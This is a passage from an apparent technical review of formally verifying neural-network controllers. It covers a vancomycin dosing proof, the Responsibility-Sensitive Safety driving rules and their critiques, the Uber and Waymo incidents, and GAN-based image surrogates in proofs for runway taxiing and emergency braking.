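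For repeated doses, the model adds up the curves of all doses so far. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an over-approximation because the body removes more drug when the total is higher. But the model already makes removal proportional to concentration, so the sum is exact within the model.

The safety property is that the total never exceeds C_safe, the level above which the drug counts as toxic. It sets no lower limit.

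### A network property and an invariant

Like the aircraft proofs of Teuber and colleagues, this one combines a property ψ of the network alone with a proof that any network satisfying ψ keeps the whole system safe. A companion paper, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), points out that Teuber and colleagues joined the two parts by hand. Sirman and colleagues instead write ψ once in Vehicle, a specification language that translates it into both queries for a network verifier and a statement for a proof assistant.

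For dosing, ψ is an open-loop property requiring that the measured concentration c plus the peak of the new dose be at most C_safe, for every c between 0 and C_safe. Once the patient's constants are fixed, the peak is the dose multiplied by a number, so ψ is linear in the network's output and an ordinary verifier can check it. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, proved it for all ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre.

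The closed-loop half is a proof of about 1,200 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step mechanically. It doesn't mention the network's weights. Its central argument is an induction over doses:

1. Just before a dose, the concentration c is at most C_safe.
2. Every earlier dose has passed its peak, because the proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least t*. Without a new dose, the concentration could only fall.
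3. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and ψ guarantees that c plus this peak is at most C_safe.
4. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when step 1 holds again.

The argument never refers to how many doses have come before, so the guarantee has no time limit.

The proof's one weak point is that Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the result. A possible fix is the formally verified program presented in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025), which checks the proofs Marabou produces. Daggitt and colleagues expect to integrate such checking into Vehicle later.

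### One dose in numbers

In their printed specification for the dosing network, Daggitt and colleagues set kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, C_safe = 30 and an interval of 2 between doses, all without units. The peak comes at t* = ln(4.5/3.5)/(4.5 − 3.5), or about 0.25. At that point, e^(−kₑt*) is about 0.41495 and e^(−kₐt*) is about 0.32274.

Vehicle cannot express these irrational numbers, so the specification rounds the first up to 0.415 and the second down to 0.3227. Rocq checks that both bounds are valid. With these values, each unit of dose raises the concentration by at most 0.45 × (0.415 − 0.3227), or about 0.0415.

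Suppose the network reads a concentration of 20. The concentration can then rise by at most 10, so ψ allows a dose of up to about 240. A dose of 240 gives an upper bound of 29.97, which satisfies ψ, while a dose of 250 gives 30.38 and would be a counterexample.

| Measured concentration | Largest permitted dose (approx.) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 722 |
| 10 | 481 |
| 20 | 240 |
| 29 | 24 |
| 29.7 to 30 | under 0.001 |

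The last row exists because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore split ψ in two and require a negligible dose, which they count as zero, in the top 1% of the range.

The bound is conservative. If the blood has already absorbed all the earlier drug, the total after a dose of 240 peaks at about 21.4 in the model, because the original 20 falls while the new dose is still arriving. Only about 0.1 is left by the next dose, so the drug hardly accumulates with these constants, although accumulation is a large part of the danger in real treatment. If the interval of 2 stands for 12 hours, half the drug disappears in about 1.2 hours. The US prescribing label, FDA's *Vancomycin Injection* (2021), gives a half-life of four to six hours for people with normal kidneys. The Rocq proof would also hold for this slower rate, but Marabou would have to check the network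 again.

Passing the check is also little evidence that the network would treat the infection effectively. A network that always returned a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy all these conditions and leave the infection untreated.

### When the patient differs from the constants

The Rocq half covers variation between patients well, since it holds for any positive volume and any two different positive rates. Marabou, however, checks the network for one set of constants at a time. A hospital could rerun the check for each patient, but would first have to know that patient's constants.

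These vary widely. *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 published models. Among the one-compartment models, the typical volume ranged from about 42 to 107 litres, and the typical clearance (the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per hour) from 1.66 to 7.23 litres. If a patient's true volume is 20% smaller than assumed, every peak is 25% higher, so a dose meant to peak at 30 reaches 37.5. The simulation that produced the training data adjusts the volume for age and weight, but ψ uses a single value, because a volume that depended on the network's inputs would make the property non-linear. Running the check with the smallest plausible volume would be safer but would lead to smaller doses.

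Changing kidney function is a more serious problem, because the proof holds the removal rate constant for the whole treatment. According to the FDA label, the half-life is four to six hours in patients with normal kidney function and 7.5 days in patients without working kidneys, a factor of roughly 36. If kₑ in the worked example falls by that factor after Marabou has checked the network, the permitted dose of 240 raises the concentration from 20 to about 40. Dialysis also changes the removal rate. One study in Xu and colleagues' review measured a clearance of 5.97 litres per hour during one form of dialysis and 2.40 without it.

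Vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the controller's doses can change kₑ, and the equations have no term for this. A stricter network property, requiring c + D/V to be at most C_safe, could allow for much of the change. The new dose would then be safe at any removal rate, provided that earlier doses still peak within the interval. In the example, this would cut the permitted dose from 240 to 100.

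The proof also assumes that the reading is exact. A reading that is too high only adds a safety margin below the limit. Xu and colleagues report that the most common assay in their 16 studies may read too high, though newer versions do so less. But if a reading may be too low by 2, the same argument guarantees only that the concentration will be at most 32 after the next dose. The method could include such errors. Daggitt and colleagues also prove that a network-controlled car in a crosswind never leaves the road, and that proof allows the position sensor to be wrong by up to 0.25 units.

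The theorem assumes a dose at every interval. A missed dose doesn't push the concentration above the upper limit, because the amount of drug in the body keeps falling and the next reading reflects the drop. The patient may be undertreated, but the specification doesn't cover that. An extra dose can push the concentration over the limit. If a nurse mistakenly gives a permitted first dose of 720 twice, the concentration approaches 60.

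There is a similar gap for drug left over from earlier treatment. The formal total counts only the controller's own doses, although ψ does limit the first dose based on the initial reading. A real sensor would also detect the leftover drug at later doses, and the induction could presumably be extended to cover it.

### How good the equations are

One-compartment models are common, making up nine of the 16 that Xu and colleagues reviewed. But all 16 describe intravenous vancomycin, whereas *Vancomycert* models a swallowed dose. According to the FDA label, the gut absorbs vancomycin poorly, and swallowed doses are not effective against infections of the blood, bones or lungs. Doctors give the drug by mouth for certain gut infections. The formula's absorption phase thus describes a route by which very little vancomycin normally reaches the blood. Sirman and colleagues say the method suits any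 oral drug, but vancomycin seems a poor example.

An infusion also produces a peak followed by a decline, so a similar induction might work with a different curve, but the single tank would still be a concern. The label reports average concentrations of 63 micrograms per millilitre at the end of an infusion, 23 two hours later and 8 after eleven hours. A one-compartment model has a constant half-life, but these figures imply a half-life of about 1.4 hours at first and 5.9 hours later, probably because the drug first spreads from the blood into other tissue. A single exponential through the two later values gives a concentration of 29 at the end of the infusion, less than half of what was measured, so the simplification underestimates the quantity that the theorem is supposed to limit.

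Xu and colleagues tested three one-compartment models on 46 measurements from 30 intensive-care patients whose data had not been used to build them. The average error exceeded 30% for all three models, and fewer than half of each model's predictions fell within 30% of the measured value. The sample is small, and such patients vary more than most. Predictions improved considerably when the researchers adjusted the models to each patient's measurements, which suggests that a controller should keep re-estimating its constants. The proof would then also have to cover the re-estimation.

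A ceiling on concentration may also be the wrong requirement. *Treatment of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Bacteremia*, a 2026 review, reports that the preferred method in guidelines is now to adjust doses by total exposure over time, because this is associated with less kidney injury than adjusting them by the lowest concentration between doses. A patient whose concentration stays just below C_safe all day satisfies the theorem but has a very high total exposure.

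### Why one inequality was enough

Most of these objections concern whether the equations and constants fit the patient, and better data could answer many of them. The proof was possible because dosing has an unusually simple structure. A single measured number, the concentration, summarises the whole history of treatment, so the network property doesn't need to mention earlier doses. After each dose, the danger is greatest at a single peak in concentration. A formula gives the height of that peak, and the danger then only decreases until the next dose.

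Giving no drug is also always a safe choice. A collision-avoidance network, by contrast, has no advisory that is safe in every encounter, and no constant can describe the decisions of the other pilot in its environment.

Sirman and colleagues believe that their method extends to any set of differential equations whose solutions are continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and have a global peak. This claim is probably too broad, because the induction also assumes that the total concentration is the sum of the curves for the separate doses. With a substance such as alcohol, the body removes a smaller fraction per hour as the concentration rises, so the total can exceed that sum, and step 3 would need a different argument.

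## Driving rules: assumptions about the road and the people on it

A car's environment includes other drivers, who decide for themselves when to brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules set limits on how road users may reasonably be expected to behave, rather than predicting what each will decide. If everyone follows the rules, no collision can happen. A car that follows them may still crash if someone else breaks them, but it is not to blame.

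No car can avoid every crash if other cars may swerve into it at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is their mathematical interpretation of "reasonable".

The rules cap the acceleration that the car's planning software may command, much like the control envelopes in the aircraft proofs. They apply regardless of how the planner works, so the planner can contain a learned component. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on the same rules, describes RSS as a "safety seal" for the car's decisions.

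### The safe following distance

The basic rule is not to hit the car in front. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
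- b_own, the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b_front, the hardest braking the front car will apply

The formula describes the worst case within these limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

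Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.375 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 21.5²/8, or about 57.8 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 43 metres.

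Every number other than the two speeds is an assumption, and changing one changes the answer:

| Change | Safe distance | What the number depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43 m | |
| Own braking at least 3 m/s² (wet road) | 62 m | The car's tyres and brakes, the road surface |
| Response time 1 s | 63 m | The car's sensors and software |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m | Another car's tyres and brakes |
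| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m | Nothing: this drops the assumption |

The wet-road row leaves the front car's braking at 8, because that car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch of road. If the rear car stays only 43 metres behind on this road, it hits the stationary front car at almost 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions is false.

The last row amounts to treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. That seems safe, since a driver cannot know how well the car ahead brakes, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

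### From one gap to a whole road

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_own until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is an induction over time, like the one for drug doses. The car starts from a safe gap. At the moment the gap becomes dangerous, the car has just enough room for the proper response, so it either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision. Once stopped, it must not set off again until the gap is safe.

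On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. The car calculates its limits for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. This keeps the computation small but restricts which rules can be used. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead.

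Pedestrians need different values. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second, and acceleration and braking of up to 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stay half a metre away. They note that the sprinter Usain Bolt has an estimated acceleration of 3.09 m/s². With that value and the same braking, the distance becomes almost a metre.

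The rules also assign priority. On some roads, a car may assume that a pedestrian on the sidewalk will not suddenly run into traffic. If one does and the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible, so a fatal collision of this kind would satisfy the specification. If the car still has room to stop, it must brake, even if it has a green light.

Hidden road users require further assumptions. Suppose a car follows another on a highway, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. To stop in time, a follower at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of about 45 metres, and drivers often keep much less. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption fails, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle although neither broke a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge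 that such a crash may have no clear culprit.

### Ice, tyres and slopes

The most detailed critique of the formula came from a project that Intel funded while it and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) first found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss collisions that happen while both are still moving.

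This happens when the rear car has the better brakes. If the same two cars brake at 8 m/s² (rear) and 4 m/s² (front), the formula gives a negative number, so the required distance is zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car while it is reacting, and another 1.5 metres before its stronger brakes bring the two speeds level, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for the missing case.

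Proof assistants can help prevent such slips. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that no collisions occur. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the logic Teuber and colleagues used for aircraft. The project also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well simulated cars agree with it.

No theorem prover can supply the braking values, though, and most of the critique concerns these. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road and on how hard the car presses on the road. A slope reduces that force, and downhill, gravity also works against the brakes. On a 10% downhill gradient, this reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s², as much as the wet road in the table. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, leaving less for braking. Brakes fade when they overheat, and a splash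 from a puddle can weaken them. The car in front may also brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres.

Road conditions can also differ between the two cars. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, they calculate a safe distance of 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 to 1 g and the front car at 0.7 to 1 g (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²). If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the safe distance is 695 metres. A car that always kept the longer distance would be impractical on a dry road.

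Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (the range of conditions in which the car is meant to work) into many small regions, such as "flat dry pavement" or "steep hill with ice". Each region has its own limits and its own proof. The car estimates which region it is in and can switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather. They concede that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, but it concentrates the uncertainty in the choice of region, where engineers can use weather reports and maps. A car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt would still rely on a proof that doesn't apply to the road it is on, and they leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

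### What the car fails to see

The formula also needs the true distance and speed of the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues point out that any series of sensor readings has a small chance of being badly wrong, which rules out a perfect proof for a real vehicle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately, using statistics instead of a proof. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving. Testing one sensing system to that standard would take about a billion hours of data, so they propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object. If two subsystems fail independently, the probability that both miss an object is the product of their separate probabilities, so each can be much less reliable than the pair. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since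 fog or low sun might impair several sensors at once.

### Measured drivers and agreed assumptions

Recordings of people's everyday driving, known as naturalistic driving data, can help to choose the limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites a study that used such data to calibrate RSS for car-following. The data can show that a limit is too low, if someone brakes harder than it allows, but not that it is high enough, because another driver may later brake harder than anyone recorded so far. According to Koopman and colleagues, most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, but some on public roads probably are. The 8 m/s² in the worked example is already below 1 g.

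Raising the limit to cover every recorded stop would lengthen every gap, so someone has to decide which behaviour is rare enough to ignore. The industry partly standardised this decision in April 2022, when the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846. According to IEEE (2022), the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. It is meant to be neutral between technologies, so it does not make RSS compulsory. Weast, the Intel co-author of the critique above, chaired the standard's working group for more than two years.

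The standard is still active, and a 2025 amendment extends it. During drafting, IEEE (2024) said the amendment would cover more scenarios and types of road user. A separate guide from 2024 describes how developers can find and validate values for the assumptions. Errors in perception and prediction remain outside the standard's scope, so a developer can comply fully even if the car doesn't recognise what is in front of it. IEEE says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

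### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In two well-documented incidents, a self-driving car's model of the road omitted or mishandled an ordinary feature. A proof that relied on the same model would have contained the same mistake, although neither incident was the failure of a formal proof.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car had been travelling at 45 mph (about 20 m/s). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done.

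The software classified each object, then predicted its path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a person would cross elsewhere if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and tracking their movement. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

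| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown by turns | Neighbouring lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
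| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to guard against false alarms. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

The missing crosswalk is only part of the explanation. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so its treatment of pedestrians never applied to her. The loss of her earlier positions probably mattered at least as much. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

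RSS would have required the car to brake for someone who had entered the road at a safe distance, whether or not she had priority. The car had enough room to stop. It first detected her about 107 metres away and could have stopped in about 29 metres at the strongest braking the software allowed, not counting the time to react and build up braking force. But RSS needs a road user's position and movement as inputs, and the software kept losing track of her movement. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions after a reclassification. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time.

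### A closed lane on the freeway

Designers may also know about a feature and still fail to handle it reliably. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It says there were no injuries or collisions.

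Similar incidents had led to a restriction and corrective measures in May, but according to the regulator, the cars kept entering construction zones. Following-distance rules would not have prevented this, because they take the lane layout as given and limit how close a car may come to other road users. A car could drive into an empty closed lane while keeping every required distance.

Waymo's overall record is much better than these events suggest. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study covering about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These averages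 are compatible with the freeway ban, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still handle a rare situation badly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that mileage could never establish the level of safety they wanted. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles. Waymo's total of 270 million miles is less than 1% of that, though it is enough to compare rates of injury crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warned that any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, raises a similar concern about Waymo's figures, since the company's cars and software may have changed since they drove many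 of those miles.

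## Camera-guided taxiing and braking: a learned model in place of the camera

The controllers verified so far received numbers such as a distance, a speed or a concentration, so an engineer could define the inputs a proof covers by giving a range for each number. A controller that steers by camera receives pixels, so the engineer would instead have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway, and no known formula does this.

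Researchers have tried to get around the problem by training a second network, called a perception surrogate, to generate the images a camera might see in a given state. The surrogate replaces the camera in the proof, which then covers every image the surrogate can generate. That set of images is mathematically precise, but the proof does not establish that it contains what a real camera would see.

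### Steering by a runway camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried this on an aircraft that taxis along a runway. (Sydney Katz led this work; the Katz of Reluplex is Guy Katz.) The aircraft, a small Cessna, rolls at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe its state: p, its sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. The software converts each picture to grey and shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels. A network estimates p and θ from these 128 values, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle, with all angles in degrees:

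φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and points straight along the runway. The rule gives a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which turns the aircraft towards the centreline at about 3.7 degrees per second. The steering straightens once the heading is 8.4 degrees towards the centreline, because the rule's two terms then cancel. At that angle the aircraft moves sideways at about 0.7 m/s, and it gradually turns back in line with the runway as p shrinks.

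The rule works only as well as the estimates. If the network always estimates the aircraft's position as 2 metres too far to one side, the aircraft settles 2 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and ends up near the middle.

Researchers had already proved local robustness to pixel noise for image networks, but Katz and colleagues point out that this noise does not represent skid marks or a change of light. Other researchers had computed images from exact camera geometry, which works only for scenes simple enough to describe geometrically.

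### From 128 pixels to four numbers

The surrogate is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training images. Here the generator receives the state (p, θ) and two latent variables, which are numbers that account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

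The training set was 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all showing the same 200-metre stretch of one runway, from positions up to 11 metres off the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off. The first generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so the team trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to copy it.

They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels and returns the estimates that set the steering angle, so existing closed-loop methods can handle it. The team divided the states into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree, as Julian and Kochenderfer had done in their aircraft proofs. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. They then used the equations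 of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn. From any starting position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there.

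The range of the latent variables is part of the environment model, and Katz and colleagues changed it after seeing the first verification results. The generator was trained with values between −1 and 1, but they noticed that values near the ends of this range often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the possible pairs of values. The change seems reasonable, since a camera would not produce those artefacts, but it relies on people's judgement of which pictures look like a runway, and the surrogate was supposed to replace that judgement with mathematics.

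### What the recall measure can show

A generator might also miss images that a camera would produce. To test for this, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find, for each training image, the most similar image the generator can produce for the same state. Recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance.

Recall can reveal a bad surrogate. One of the team's small generators produced only views from between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it would not have covered any view with a dash in the picture. That generator's recall was clearly worse than that of the one the team chose.

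Even with high recall, the nearest generated image is almost never identical to the training image. A distance of 1 could mean that a single pixel has changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels are off by about 9% of the brightness range. The proof covers only the generated images, so strictly speaking it does not cover even the training images, and the controller might steer differently on them. A proof that included all images within some distance of a generated one could close this gap, and Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with pixel noise as future work.

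The team also measured recall on the images that the generator had learned from, so the result shows little about new ones. The training set contains one stretch of one runway in one simulator, and the team left other weather and times of day for later. No measurement on these images can reveal what is missing from all of them, so a generator could have perfect recall on this set and never produce a runway with snow-covered markings.

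### Why a slow, distant car seemed to crash

The second test case is an emergency braking system that should stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times per second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a second network turns the estimate and the true speed into a braking command. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replaced the camera with a GAN that generates the image from the distance and four latent variables. They divided the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s.

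The usual method of computing one step at a time could not prove a single cell safe, even with the obstacle almost 60 metres away and the car almost at a standstill, because of rounding. A car at 0.3 m/s moves only 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but if it starts at the edge of its cell, it enters the next one. The method then counts every position in the new cell as possible, including the far edge, so the car can enter another cell in the following step. Speed is rounded in the same way. It drops by at least 0.13 m/s per step, but the car may still be in the lowest speed band, so the method counts 0.3 m/s as possible again. As a result, an almost stationary car appears to cover 60 metres in about five seconds.

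Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by joining several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. On the taxiing system, joining two steps shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. On the braking system, joining two steps was enough to prove 384 cells safe, and joining three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions in another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more than three steps made the network too large to analyse in practice.

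Slowing the controller left fewer cells undecided, because the car covers more ground between roundings. The undecided share was 7.4% at ten commands per second instead of twenty, and 3.5% at five. The slower controllers were slightly worse at avoiding collisions, with 1.7% more unsafe cells at ten commands per second and 4.4% more at five, so the version that was easiest to verify was also the least safe of the three.

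### All 10,000 cells decided

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) classified every cell as safe or unsafe for the original controller and the same GAN. The same researchers had built CLIPPER, the closed-loop verifier from the aircraft section. Their procedure first runs 5,000 random simulations in each cell and marks the cell as unsafe if any ends in a collision. For the remaining cells, it computes reachable sets forwards in time and splits cells where the bounds are too loose. If that fails, it takes the reachable set at an intermediate time and searches backwards from a collision to show that no state in the set can lead to one.

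The procedure verified 6,536 cells and falsified 3,464 in 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved took less than ten of those hours. The backward search settled 3,774 cells, more than any other part of the procedure.

The system fails in more than a third of its cells, but in many of these the car is already too close to stop. The appendix defines a collision as d ≤ 0 and gives the deceleration as 2.53 m/s² without braking, plus up to 5.40 m/s² from the brakes. Full braking therefore slows the car at 7.93 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of v²/(2 × 7.93), or about 25 metres from 20 m/s and 57 metres from 30 m/s. In 31.5% of the whole range of states, the car has less distance than it needs to stop. Allowing for the 0.05-second steps, about 3,300 cells contain at least one such state, and no controller could make those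 cells safe.

The model car has so much drag that it slows at 2.53 m/s² even with its brakes off. As a result, it stops in time from many states whatever the controller does.

| What the braking command can change | Cells (approx.) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: from some states in the cell, even full braking is too late | 3,300 | All falsified |
| Nothing: the car stops in time even without braking | 3,800 | All verified |
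| Whether the car stops in time | 2,900 | 2,750 verified, 150 falsified |

The controller thus fails in roughly 5% of the cells where its decisions matter. A falsified cell may also contain safe states, since one collision is enough to mark it. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the 3,800 in the middle row, which are safe for any braking command and therefore for any camera image. So at least about 1,100 of the 3,868 cells they left undecided are safe whatever the camera shows.

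The definition of a collision includes no safety margin, so a car that stops one centimetre from the obstacle counts as safe. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software, which a later section covers.

### Which images the braking proof covers

The complete result depends on the images that Cai and colleagues' GAN can generate, and the proof restricts each of the GAN's four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01. According to the published description of the network, the generator draws these variables from a standard normal distribution, in which values of 1 or −1 are common. Four random draws would all fall within the permitted range about four times in a billion, so the proof covers something close to a single image for each distance.

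Widening the range would make the analysis harder, and the meaning of the wider range would still be unclear. A GAN's latent variables have no physical units, so nobody can say whether a value of 0.01 corresponds to a passing cloud or to nightfall.

Akinwande and colleagues propose a surrogate whose latent variables are physical quantities. They call it a stochastic world model, a network that has learned to generate what an observer would see in an environment and can produce different images of the same state. In the colour version of the braking system, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The distance passes through several layers that build up the scene, and the sun's altitude enters only at the end, where it scales and shifts the values of whole channels. The image's geometry therefore depends on the distance, while the sun's altitude changes its appearance.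 This design would probably capture general dimming better than a long shadow or a patch of glare.

The training data consisted of 13,056 images from 240 drives in the driving simulator CARLA. The sun stayed still during each drive, but in the proof its altitude can change at every step, so it can jump from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second.

This over-approximation is useful because the permitted sequences include a sun that stays still and any gradual change, so the proof covers both. Treating the lighting as random noise would be less safe. Random errors in the estimated distance partly cancel out over many images, but a low sun might make the obstacle look too far away in every image until the car hits it. A proof that allows any sequence must also cover that case.

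The drawback is that a collision may occur only if the sunlight flickers in a way it never would on a real road. This can affect only about 200 of the 3,498 cells falsified in the colour version, because the others contain states in which the car is already too close to stop. Impossible sequences may also make safe cells harder to verify. So far the procedure has verified 4,677 cells of the colour version and left 1,825 undecided, most of them because it has not yet analysed them. That took 550 hours of computing, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing could take about 3,600.

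An engineer can read the assumption "any sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees" and compare it with conditions outside. However, the assumption does not cover rain, fog, a dirty lens, a different road or an obstacle of another shape.

### How faithful the images are

Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with simulator images that they had not used to train their own models. Structural similarity measures how closely the local patterns in two images match, and identical images score 1. The pixel error is the root mean square difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

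| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | Structural similarity | Pixel error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway | GAN (Katz and colleagues) | 232,000 | 0.849 | 0.041 |
| Runway | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 | 0.032 |
| Road, grey | GAN (Cai and colleagues) | 430,000 | 0.449 | 0.186 |
| Road, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 | 0.167 |
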